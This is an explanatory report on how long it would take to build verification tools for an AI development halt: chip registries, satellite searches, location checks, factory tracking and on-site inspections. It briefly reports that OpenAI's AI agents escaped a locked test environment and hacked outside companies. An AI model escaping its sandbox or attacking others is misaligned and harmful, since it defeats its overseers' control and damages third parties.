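# Lead times for building AI compute verification before a halt

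## What a halt has to verify and what counts as lead time

A halt is an enforced national or international stop to building AI systems beyond an agreed level. Rival governments could agree to one and still doubt each other, because a country that continued in secret would pull ahead of those that stopped. Proposals for a halt therefore include verification, which is any process by which one party checks whether another is keeping to the agreement. Most of these proposals would check AI chips, the specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, on which companies train and run large models. The proposed tools range from an official register of chip owners to tamper-proof devices inside servers, and many exist only on paper or as prototypes. A tool's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works at the scale an agreement needs.

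Lead times became a practical matter in 2026. On June 4 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, the first leading AI company to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and institutional "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement's page listed 1,171 signatories shortly after publication, and the blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2.

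The signatories have not asked anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies want the option of slowing down later, with neutral, government-backed verification that holds every competitor to the same rules at the same time. They will not have this option until the verification tools exist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked with the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

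### Why proposals check chips

Building a large AI model takes algorithms, data and computing power ("compute"). A developer can copy algorithms and data in minutes and hide the copies almost anywhere. Inspectors also can't establish a model's properties by examining the finished model. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, current methods for understanding the inner workings of models are too weak to prove anything about them to another party.

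Compute is easier to check because it is physical. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, and the board says the amount has doubled about every six months for a decade. The machines fill large buildings, inspectors can count them, and a government can keep them from a buyer, which it cannot do with an idea. Few firms make them. According to the board, a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Other parts of the supply chain are just as concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

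Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against relying instead on finding the data centers that house the chips. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centers are likely to hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites. A state could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each. If the split made training 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

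Agreements that restrict compute usually measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an agreement bans training or requires monitoring, and negotiators can write it as a total (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second). An H100 chip performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the number format most common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day. Reaching a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would then take about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a violator would need roughly one in every 7,000 of them for those 100 days.

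The number of chips needed to train a given model falls while the tools are being built, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 2,900 chips when the agreement began would take about 320 two years later. A tool with a two-year lead time has to work on the smaller cluster, which is much easier to hide.

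### The three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever someone has enough chips to break the agreement, those chips must be under control. Three tasks follow from this.

Inspectors must bring existing chips under monitoring. Owners would declare most of them when the agreement takes effect, and these chips are called declared compute. Finding the rest, called undeclared compute, depends on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to become unworkable before the other two as thresholds fall, because a small cluster looks much like any other room full of computers.

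Verifying a halt also requires tracking new chips from the factory, through packaging, and into a monitored building. The narrow supply chain makes this much easier, since Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Successful tracking keeps new chips from reaching hidden sites, which limits the search for hidden chips to the agreement's first months or years. If tracking fails, governments can stop production altogether.

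A halt also has to verify what the monitored chips are doing, because an owner can declare a data center honestly and lie about the work inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides this into checking that the declared work happened as described, that it obeys the rules, and that it accounts for all the computing the site could have done. Any computing left unaccounted for could have been used for a secret training run.

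The difficulty of this third task depends heavily on what the agreement allows. If every monitored chip must stay switched off, inspectors only have to confirm that the power is off and remains off, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. If the agreement bans new training but lets companies keep serving existing models to customers, inspectors have to tell one kind of computation from another, without seeing trade secrets, on machines that belong to the party under suspicion. Most of the technically ambitious tools exist to solve that problem. They make a halt easier for the public and industry to tolerate, and therefore more likely to last. But a crude halt could begin without them, and phased plans rely on this to start with blunt restrictions and refine them later.

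### The five steps of lead time

Estimates usually give a single span of years for a tool, but that span can cover very different amounts of work. Splitting lead time into five steps is more useful: research and design, testing against attacks by a hostile state, manufacture, installation, and acceptance by the rival. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar order for the early part, with development and pilot programs first, then world-class attack testing, then manufacture and adoption. They recommend this order because few organizations can do the later work and their time is scarce.

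Research and design have barely started for many tools. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They knew of two partial exceptions: $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and $2–10 million that a funder announced for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

Testing takes longer than it would for a commercial product because the attacker is a government. Ordinary computer security can usually rely on at least one trusted party, such as the chip designer, the manufacturer or the cloud company. In the cases Baker and colleagues consider, all of these may be colluding on their government's orders. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent that has physical possession of the chips and may spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. If testing finds a serious flaw, engineers have to revise the design.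 Past success is also a weak guide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the history of trusted execution environments, the sealed areas of a processor that protect code even from the machine's owner, and warns that security demonstrated under data-center assumptions may not carry over to devices elsewhere.

Manufacturing time depends on the device. A small auxiliary processor that only monitors an AI chip can be slow and simple, so factories can make many of them quickly, but a new AI chip with built-in security has to compete for capacity on the world's most advanced production lines. Technicians can install a retrofit only on chips they can find and physically reach, so this step has to wait for the register and the inspectors. New chips need no retrofit, but the old ones stay dangerous until they leave service.

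Getting the rival to accept the verification equipment is the step that engineers control least. Both sides must believe that the equipment will not leak their secrets and that the other side has not planted a backdoor, a hidden function that defeats the check. Scher and Thiergart think it could take years of collaboration to establish a data center that both sides trust to examine sensitive work. A purely national halt could skip most of this process, since a regulator checking domestic companies does not need a foreign government to approve the equipment.

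The steps can overlap. Engineers from both countries could review a design from its first draft, and a government in a hurry could pay factories to start production before testing ends, at the risk of scrapping the result. Experts still disagree about the total lead time. For hardware that would be useful between rival states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years to reach production at scale, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility". A spread that wide must come from disagreement about whether any device can withstand attack by a hostile state and win its trust, rather than from disagreement about money.

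### From the laboratory to use: one example

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a box that sits on the cables between a data center and the outside world and computes a fingerprint of all the traffic. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, but if the owner later changes the data, it will no longer match the fingerprint. An inspector could pick some fingerprints, have the owner send the matching data to a secure facility, and check there that the declared work produces that traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

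Even if the team delivers the box on time and it works perfectly in the laboratory, an inspector still could not use it. The design does not include the secure facility that would rerun the work or the rules for judging whether that work was legal. Guards or cameras would have to make sure that no other cable or hidden transmitter carries data out of the building. A large site might need many units, perhaps one for every few thousand processors. The box would also have to withstand tests in which state-level attackers try to smuggle data past it.

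The design does unusually well on acceptance because no single processor in it has to be trusted by both sides. Passive optical splitters let each party see what the other's equipment transmits. Cankaya and colleagues chose this approach because trust in a shared chip is hard to establish, and they cite a survey that concluded no single method of inspecting chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. The project was built to shorten acceptance, the most political step, but the "few months" covers part of research and design, and nearly all of the testing, manufacture and installation is still ahead.

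### How the most detailed estimates were made

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, produced the most detailed set of lead times. Their report is dated November 2024 and appeared in a public paper archive in June 2025. They reviewed the literature, talked to experts, rated the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms, and estimated each one's lead time as a range of years.

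The range is their estimate of the time needed to "design and implement" the mechanism, assuming worldwide political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, so that money, staff and legal authority are not obstacles. A rating of High means they know of no major technical hurdle. Medium means the mechanism needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably finish in a year. Low covers projects that are very difficult technically or nearly hopeless politically.

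The rating and the range measure different things. For example, checking a chip's location by timing its replies to distant servers is rated High but is still estimated to take several years, because today's chips may not protect their secret keys well enough and new chips may be needed.

Technical research is the largest part of most of the figures. For mechanisms that require new chips, Scher and Thiergart add the time those chips need to become a large share of the world's computing power. Their discussion of secure new chips also allows for testing and for building mutual trust, but the tables do not show how much of each range those steps take up. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they describe as quick and preliminary. It seems safest to read the figures as how soon a determined world might finish, and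 to expect a government with an ordinary budget and a reluctant partner to take longer.

Design and software testing, however, could well go faster than Scher and Thiergart assumed, because researchers have done part of the design work since 2024 and AI now does much of the programming. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. Baker and colleagues say AI could also make it cheaper to prove mathematically that a design has no flaws of a given kind. There is less reason to expect chip factories to move faster, or two governments to decide sooner whether to trust the same device.

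## Registering AI chips and finding unregistered ones

A chip registry is a record of who owns each AI chip and where it is. Building one takes no new hardware and little research, because most of the work is writing a law, collecting declarations and checking them. The estimated lead time for registries of chips and data centers is under one year. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations.

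### Building the list

The registry's first entries would come from the companies that design the chips. Five of them (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Each company could give the registry a list of every AI chip it has delivered, with the serial number, date and buyer. No such list is public. Chipmakers do not consistently disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate.

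The buyer named in a chipmaker's sales records is often not the chips' final owner. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI notes that this can be a firm that assembles servers and passes them on. A registry therefore also needs declarations from the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from cloud companies, and some data centers belong to joint ventures, so a useful declaration would name the owner, the operator, the main tenants and the building.

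Declarations from five US companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Google alone holds about a quarter.

Officials would then match the two lists chip by chip. Suppose a chipmaker reports delivering 1,000 chips to one server assembler, and the assembler's customers declare 940 of those serial numbers. Investigators would know which 60 chips are missing, who last had them and when. A false declaration can still pass, because an owner can report the serial number of a chip that has left the building. Inspectors would have to count the chips on site before officials could rely on the match.

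Owners would also have to report every later sale, move, repair and disposal, or the list would soon be out of date. Koopmanschap and Barten want the agreement to make refusal the default when someone asks to transfer chips out of the monitored system. They expect it to become easier to divert chips during transport as compute thresholds fall.

A determined government could have the law, forms and penalties in place well within a year. At first, the registry would contain only what owners had chosen to report. Making it reliable would require counting chips, resolving mismatches and searching for undeclared chips, and a legal deadline can't guarantee when that work will be finished. Rival states would each compile their own list and have to decide whether to believe the other's. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that problem out of their analysis. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty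 disputes, which they say may cause trouble sooner than the technical limits do.

### What today's records cover

Public data give a rough idea of how many chips a registry would have to add. Koopmanschap and Barten report 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, but that figure, which comes from Epoch AI, is the number of H100-equivalents sold through 2025, a measure of computing power. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one of Google's recent TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. A registry has to list physical chips, and for the newest models there are fewer of those than the totals suggest. The Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents but only about 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

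Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million (78%) of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents trace to a named company. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, which the data do not list individually, and 3.4 million belong to other owners. That last group is probably mostly unremarkable and includes smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

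A million H100-equivalents is about 5% of the total. Even if investigators reduced the missing share to 1%, about 200,000 H100-equivalents would still be missing, enough for nearly 70 clusters of 2,900. A cluster of that size could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

Some chips are missing from the official record because they were smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all AI compute in the country and is not included in the figure of 1.1 million for Chinese customers. Customs records are one way to detect this trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with a smuggling route,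 but it does not show where the servers are now.

Demand-side estimates are no more precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from the computing needs of Chinese AI services and training runs that China has a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. If only 20% of the country's chips are busy at any moment, the same demand implies 2.8 million. Outsiders using this method therefore cannot estimate China's stock to within a factor of five, and a negotiator would have little evidence for checking a Chinese declaration.

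Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had identified the facilities holding 15% of the world's AI chips. That share appears to date from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. The coverage has grown a great deal since, according to later Epoch AI figures, including those in *AI data centers* and its current methodology.

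| Date of estimate | Sites covered | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| March 2026 | not given | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

The share tripled in about 13 months. This is encouraging for lead times because a research group did it using open sources, without the power to demand answers from companies. A government with legal authority over those companies should be able to list large data centers faster.

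However, the progress so far has come from the easy cases. Epoch AI puts the 99 sites' total capacity for computing equipment at 15.7 gigawatts, an average of about 159 megawatts (MW) each. Data centers under 100 MW are less likely to attract press reports, and Epoch AI acknowledges that there are many of them, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

### How investigators look for undeclared sites

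Most searches for data centers start with written sources and then turn to satellite images. Epoch AI learns of data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and permit filings, then buys images to confirm them. After a newspaper mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the backup diesel generators, which give a rough indication of how much power the site will draw.

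In the images, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Analysts can also estimate the computing capacity by counting the fans on the cooling units. The method works across borders. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

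Cooling is also why the method fails for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 MW, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100s. A facility of that size needs large water-cooled chillers or cooling towers, but its building can fit on about 2,000 square meters. That combination is unusual. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

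A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings, so an analyst could not identify it from its roof.

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes mainly from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single open-source analysis cannot establish the size of the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better.

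The practical limit may be higher. A classifier judges a building that someone has already picked out, whereas a search has to cover a whole country. Some large sites also lack the usual signature. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Because the limit is in megawatts, more computing fits beneath it as chips become more efficient. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site used by OpenAI, 10 MW of equipment now provides about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

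Electricity records can narrow the search if utilities cooperate. AI data centers tend to draw a lot of power steadily day and night, unlike offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW. A hidden 0.1 MW cluster would be harder to find, because there are many more data centers to check at that size and its power use would blend in with that of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

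Financial and human sources can reveal unregistered chips whatever the building looks like. Sales records, bank transfers and customs data can show that chips went to a buyer who never declared them. Whistleblowers can supply an address, and a protected channel for them needs no new technology. These sources are also less effective for small sites, which employ fewer people and leave less paperwork. Combining independent methods makes detection more likely. If a site had a 50% chance of escaping each of three independent methods, it would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three.

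Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

They call the threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and the search for hidden sites stops working below a cluster size that is uncomfortably large. Three of the eight proposals they compared set a processing speed above which a site needs a license or monitoring. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each H100, the limit is about 1,000 chips in Aguirre's proposal and 100 in the one by Miotti and colleagues, while Scher and colleagues set theirs directly at 16. All three limits are far below the size that satellites can find. Two of the proposals also prohibit speeds above a higher limit, equal to about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s, and a search has a reasonable chance of finding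 sites that large. A registry can therefore support a ban on very large clusters fairly soon, but for small ones it will depend on honest declarations and on having tracked the chips from the start.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification would let the registry check chips' listed locations without sending someone to every building. A server at a known place sends the chip a question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit over fiber would be about 400 kilometers. Slow networks can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but never nearer, so the verifier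 repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

Timing places a chip only within a general region. That is often enough for export controls, because the government wants to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia has gone to China. Enforcing a halt requires knowing whether the chip is still in its declared building, and timing alone cannot distinguish that building from another across town. Scher and Thiergart see one advantage in this imprecision, which is that an owner may accept a check that reveals only the chip's general location.

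The reply also has to come from the right chip, so each chip would hold a private key, a secret number it uses to sign its answers. The registry would hold the matching public key to check the signature. These keys would identify a chip much better than a serial number on a label. But the method depends on the private key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue.

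The estimated lead time for location verification is two to four years. Timing a chip's response is simple, and much of the wait is for hardware that can protect the cryptographic key. Scher and Thiergart describe building this protection into new chips or adding a secondary processor alongside chips already in use.

When a chip stops responding, the registry's operators also learn little about where it went, because the owner may have scrapped it, unplugged it or moved it. Location checks are most useful for prompting an inspection of a particular building, and they cannot find a chip that was never enrolled.

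### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require some form of location checking, although its purpose is to stop smuggling. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, saying that the technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have had fewer doubts. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review story, quotes Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalling the company's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

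Nvidia already has software that could do part of the job. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. The company would not tell Reuters whether this could prevent smuggling. Because the tool is meant for customers monitoring their own equipment, a verifier could not rely on it without some assurance that the customer had not tampered with the results.

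As of mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering for the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. If the act became law at the end of 2026, the requirement would be due by the end of 2027.

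That one-year deadline is compatible with an estimate of two to four years, which is for a check that a hostile government could not defeat. The act mainly targets smugglers and requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The Commerce Department could also satisfy the act without location signals, because the text allows other mechanisms, including audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the audits need only be "periodic". The quoted text doesn't require them to be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare.

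The larger gap for a halt is geographic, because the act covers chips that go abroad, while Epoch AI says that most data center capacity is in the United States. Such a law would give the US government a partial record of chips in other countries, but it would give the Chinese government no information about chips in the United States. It would help a later agreement mostly by providing experience. Engineers would learn how often compliant chips fail the test, and chipmakers would have a reason to build better key storage into their next designs.

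The under-one-year estimate for registries counts only the time after a government has decided to act. The bill's history also shows that reaching that decision can take a long time. Eighteen months after its introduction, the bill was still under negotiation, even though it was fairly modest and had a national-security purpose.

### Recording chips at the factory

For chips not yet made, a registry can avoid most of these problems by recording each chip at the factory and tracking it from there. Packaging, the step that joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, is a convenient point to count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the packaging method used for leading AI chips, with no alternative at comparable scale.

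Counting memory stacks provides an independent check on the number of chips. If a chip design uses six stacks of memory, six million stacks can supply at most one million chips. Monitors at the three memory makers could compare deliveries with the number of finished chips that the packaging plants report. Stacks that never turn up in a registered chip would be a reason to look for an unreported packaging line.

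Monitors would need access to TSMC and its suppliers, and China would also have to open its own chip production to them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers now get more AI computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia, at least on paper specifications. A registry without Chinese production records would miss the fastest-changing part of China's chip stock.

A state might try to keep chips out of these records by making them in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly make leading AI chips today, though secret production will become easier as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Even then, the factory would be larger and easier to notice than the data center it supplied, so the search for hidden data centers would fail before the search for hidden factories.

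Factory records don't cover chips sold before the records begin, which is the main reason to start them early. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total ever sold grows at about the same rate. That total was 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it keeps growing at this rate, a factory registry that opened at the end of 2026 would leave about 50 million H100-equivalents of older chips to trace through declarations and searches, and one that opened a year later would leave about 126 million.

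Growth also helps the registry once it is running. If sales kept growing at the same pace for two years after it opened, chips sold before then would make up 1/2.5<sup>2</sup>, or 16%, of all the AI computing power ever sold, and the registry would have tracked the other 84% from the factory. If a halt stopped production sooner, the registry would have tracked a smaller share, but the number of untracked chips would still have stopped rising on the day it opened.

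Scher and Thiergart list supply chain tracking, along with tracking and centralizing existing chips, among the mechanisms whose development has to begin early. Governments could start both before agreeing to any halt. Chipmakers and the largest cloud companies could report to a national registry now, and governments could use those records under a later agreement, subject to whatever checks the other side demanded.

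## Inspectors and cameras inside data centers and AI companies

A government that doubts its rival's chip registry will want to send its own inspectors to check it, which requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately if the host country granted access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them "currently deployable" but adds that they take a great deal of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. Monitoring between visits requires cameras and seals, or resident inspectors, and a large resident force takes time to build.

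### The first day

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out inspectors' duties in a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each country would have 120 days to list its chips and move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared building. A staged alternative would start with sites that have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, then add those with more than 10,000 over the next 30. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are.

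Inspectors would have to stop chips from moving before they counted them. Otherwise an owner could move the same servers between sites and have them counted twice. The draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and lets inspectors watch it. It also treats broken chips as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction, since an owner could easily claim that a missing chip had broken.

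Scher and Thiergart propose verifying the chip count by checking a random sample. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has removed 1,000 of them, or 1%. Each randomly picked chip then has a 99% chance of being there. The chance that 300 picks are all present is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so inspectors who check 300 chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At one chip a minute, the work takes five hours. If the owner has removed only 100 chips, the same confidence takes about 3,000 picks, or 50 hours, which five people could finish in two days.

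A chip in the right slot may be a dummy with a copied serial number, so inspectors would want to run a test calculation on some chips and take a few apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive testing of sample hardware, short-notice visits and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. The framework's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could enter the buildings within days of an agreement, but the strictest inspections would come later.

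If the halt requires chips to be off, inspectors can have the operator disconnect the building from the grid and its backup generators. This also stops any other computing in the building, so the operator could instead unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors could confirm this in person or by camera. The draft treaty requires chips to be shut down wherever available methods can't give enough assurance about what they are doing, and it requires continued checks that they stay off.

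Electricity meters are good for checking that a data center has shut down but poor for detecting undeclared chips in one that is still running. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), so 1,000 undeclared chips would add 1.3 MW. That is easy to see in a building that should be shut down. But AI data centers typically average only 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. A 130 MW site with no undeclared chips would therefore leave 26 to 52 MW unused, and an extra 1.3 MW would go unnoticed within that margin.

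### Cameras, seals and gates

Data centers already have security cameras. Inspectors could ask for access to them, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own. These cameras would point at the racks and cables to show whether anyone adds, removes or swaps a chip or changes the connections between chips. Baker and colleagues add that cameras can protect other verification equipment from tampering, and that inspectors could check a building's construction for hidden rooms. Cameras cannot show what a chip is computing, so they are most useful where the chips are off or where other equipment limits what the chips can do.

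The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Scher and colleagues report that it monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or door since the last visit. That averages about two cameras and 33 seals per facility. Data centers would need far more cameras, because a large one contains thousands of racks and technicians have to reach them for repairs.

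Inspectors would also need to control what enters and leaves. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of under two years for continuous perimeter and portal monitoring, in which all equipment must pass through a few gates that both sides watch. They rate its feasibility as High and think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if the two sides could monitor them jointly.

The main precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors stationed outside former missile plants could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, but they did not enter the plants. AI chips are much harder to stop at a gate, because a chip fits in a bag and inspectors can tell little about what it can do by looking at it. Guards would have to search people and parcels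 as well as trucks, and working data centers take regular deliveries of spare parts.

Someone could also copy a model to an undeclared site over network cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties might jointly monitor the traffic to prevent this. The monitoring would require devices that have not yet passed the tests a hostile state would demand.

### Whole-lab inspection

Cameras and chip counts work well for a crude halt, but a government that wants AI companies to keep operating under limits has to know what their researchers are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposed "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use.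 An inspector would see about as much as the company's head of information security but could not change or run anything.

The proposal relies on monitoring that companies already do. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and of the computing jobs that staff submit. To give inspectors visibility, companies would then mostly need to grant them permissions. Inspectors could direct AI agents to read the records and flag suspicious entries. The inspectors could then question the employees involved and look at the hardware.

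With this access, inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules. To keep AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether these are attempts to build more capable models. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision. They could examine the datasets used for post-training, the training that follows a model's main run, to see which abilities a company is trying to improve. A rule might permit post-training that makes a model safer or better at medicine but prohibit post-training that makes it more capable in general.

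AI Frontiers says none of this requires an invention, which seems right for access. It is less certain that inspectors would catch cheating. A run on 2,900 H100s could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days while using about 0.2% of the capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2, which has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of the site's work could still miss such a run.

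The logs also belong to the company under inspection. Software that accurately records ordinary employees' work may not do so once the company's own government wants the records falsified. If inspectors search the logs with the company's AI agents, the company controls the search tool as well. AI Frontiers also suggests using outside AI systems, but both governments would have to trust them. Interviews and whistleblowers help expose false records, because people have to maintain them.

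### Would governments let inspectors see this much?

Many governments would refuse to let in inspectors or cameras, to protect trade and military secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because what a state reveals to show that it is complying may also make it less safe. They call this tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

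Such objections have stopped inspections before. The US drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper also says that governments checked the arms control agreements of the early 1970s with satellites, seismographs and intelligence work.

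AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs, publish their research and post breakthroughs where the whole company can read them. A foreign government can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware on its way to the data center. A country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival anyway, so it would lose little by admitting inspectors. AI Frontiers also notes that Russian and American inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

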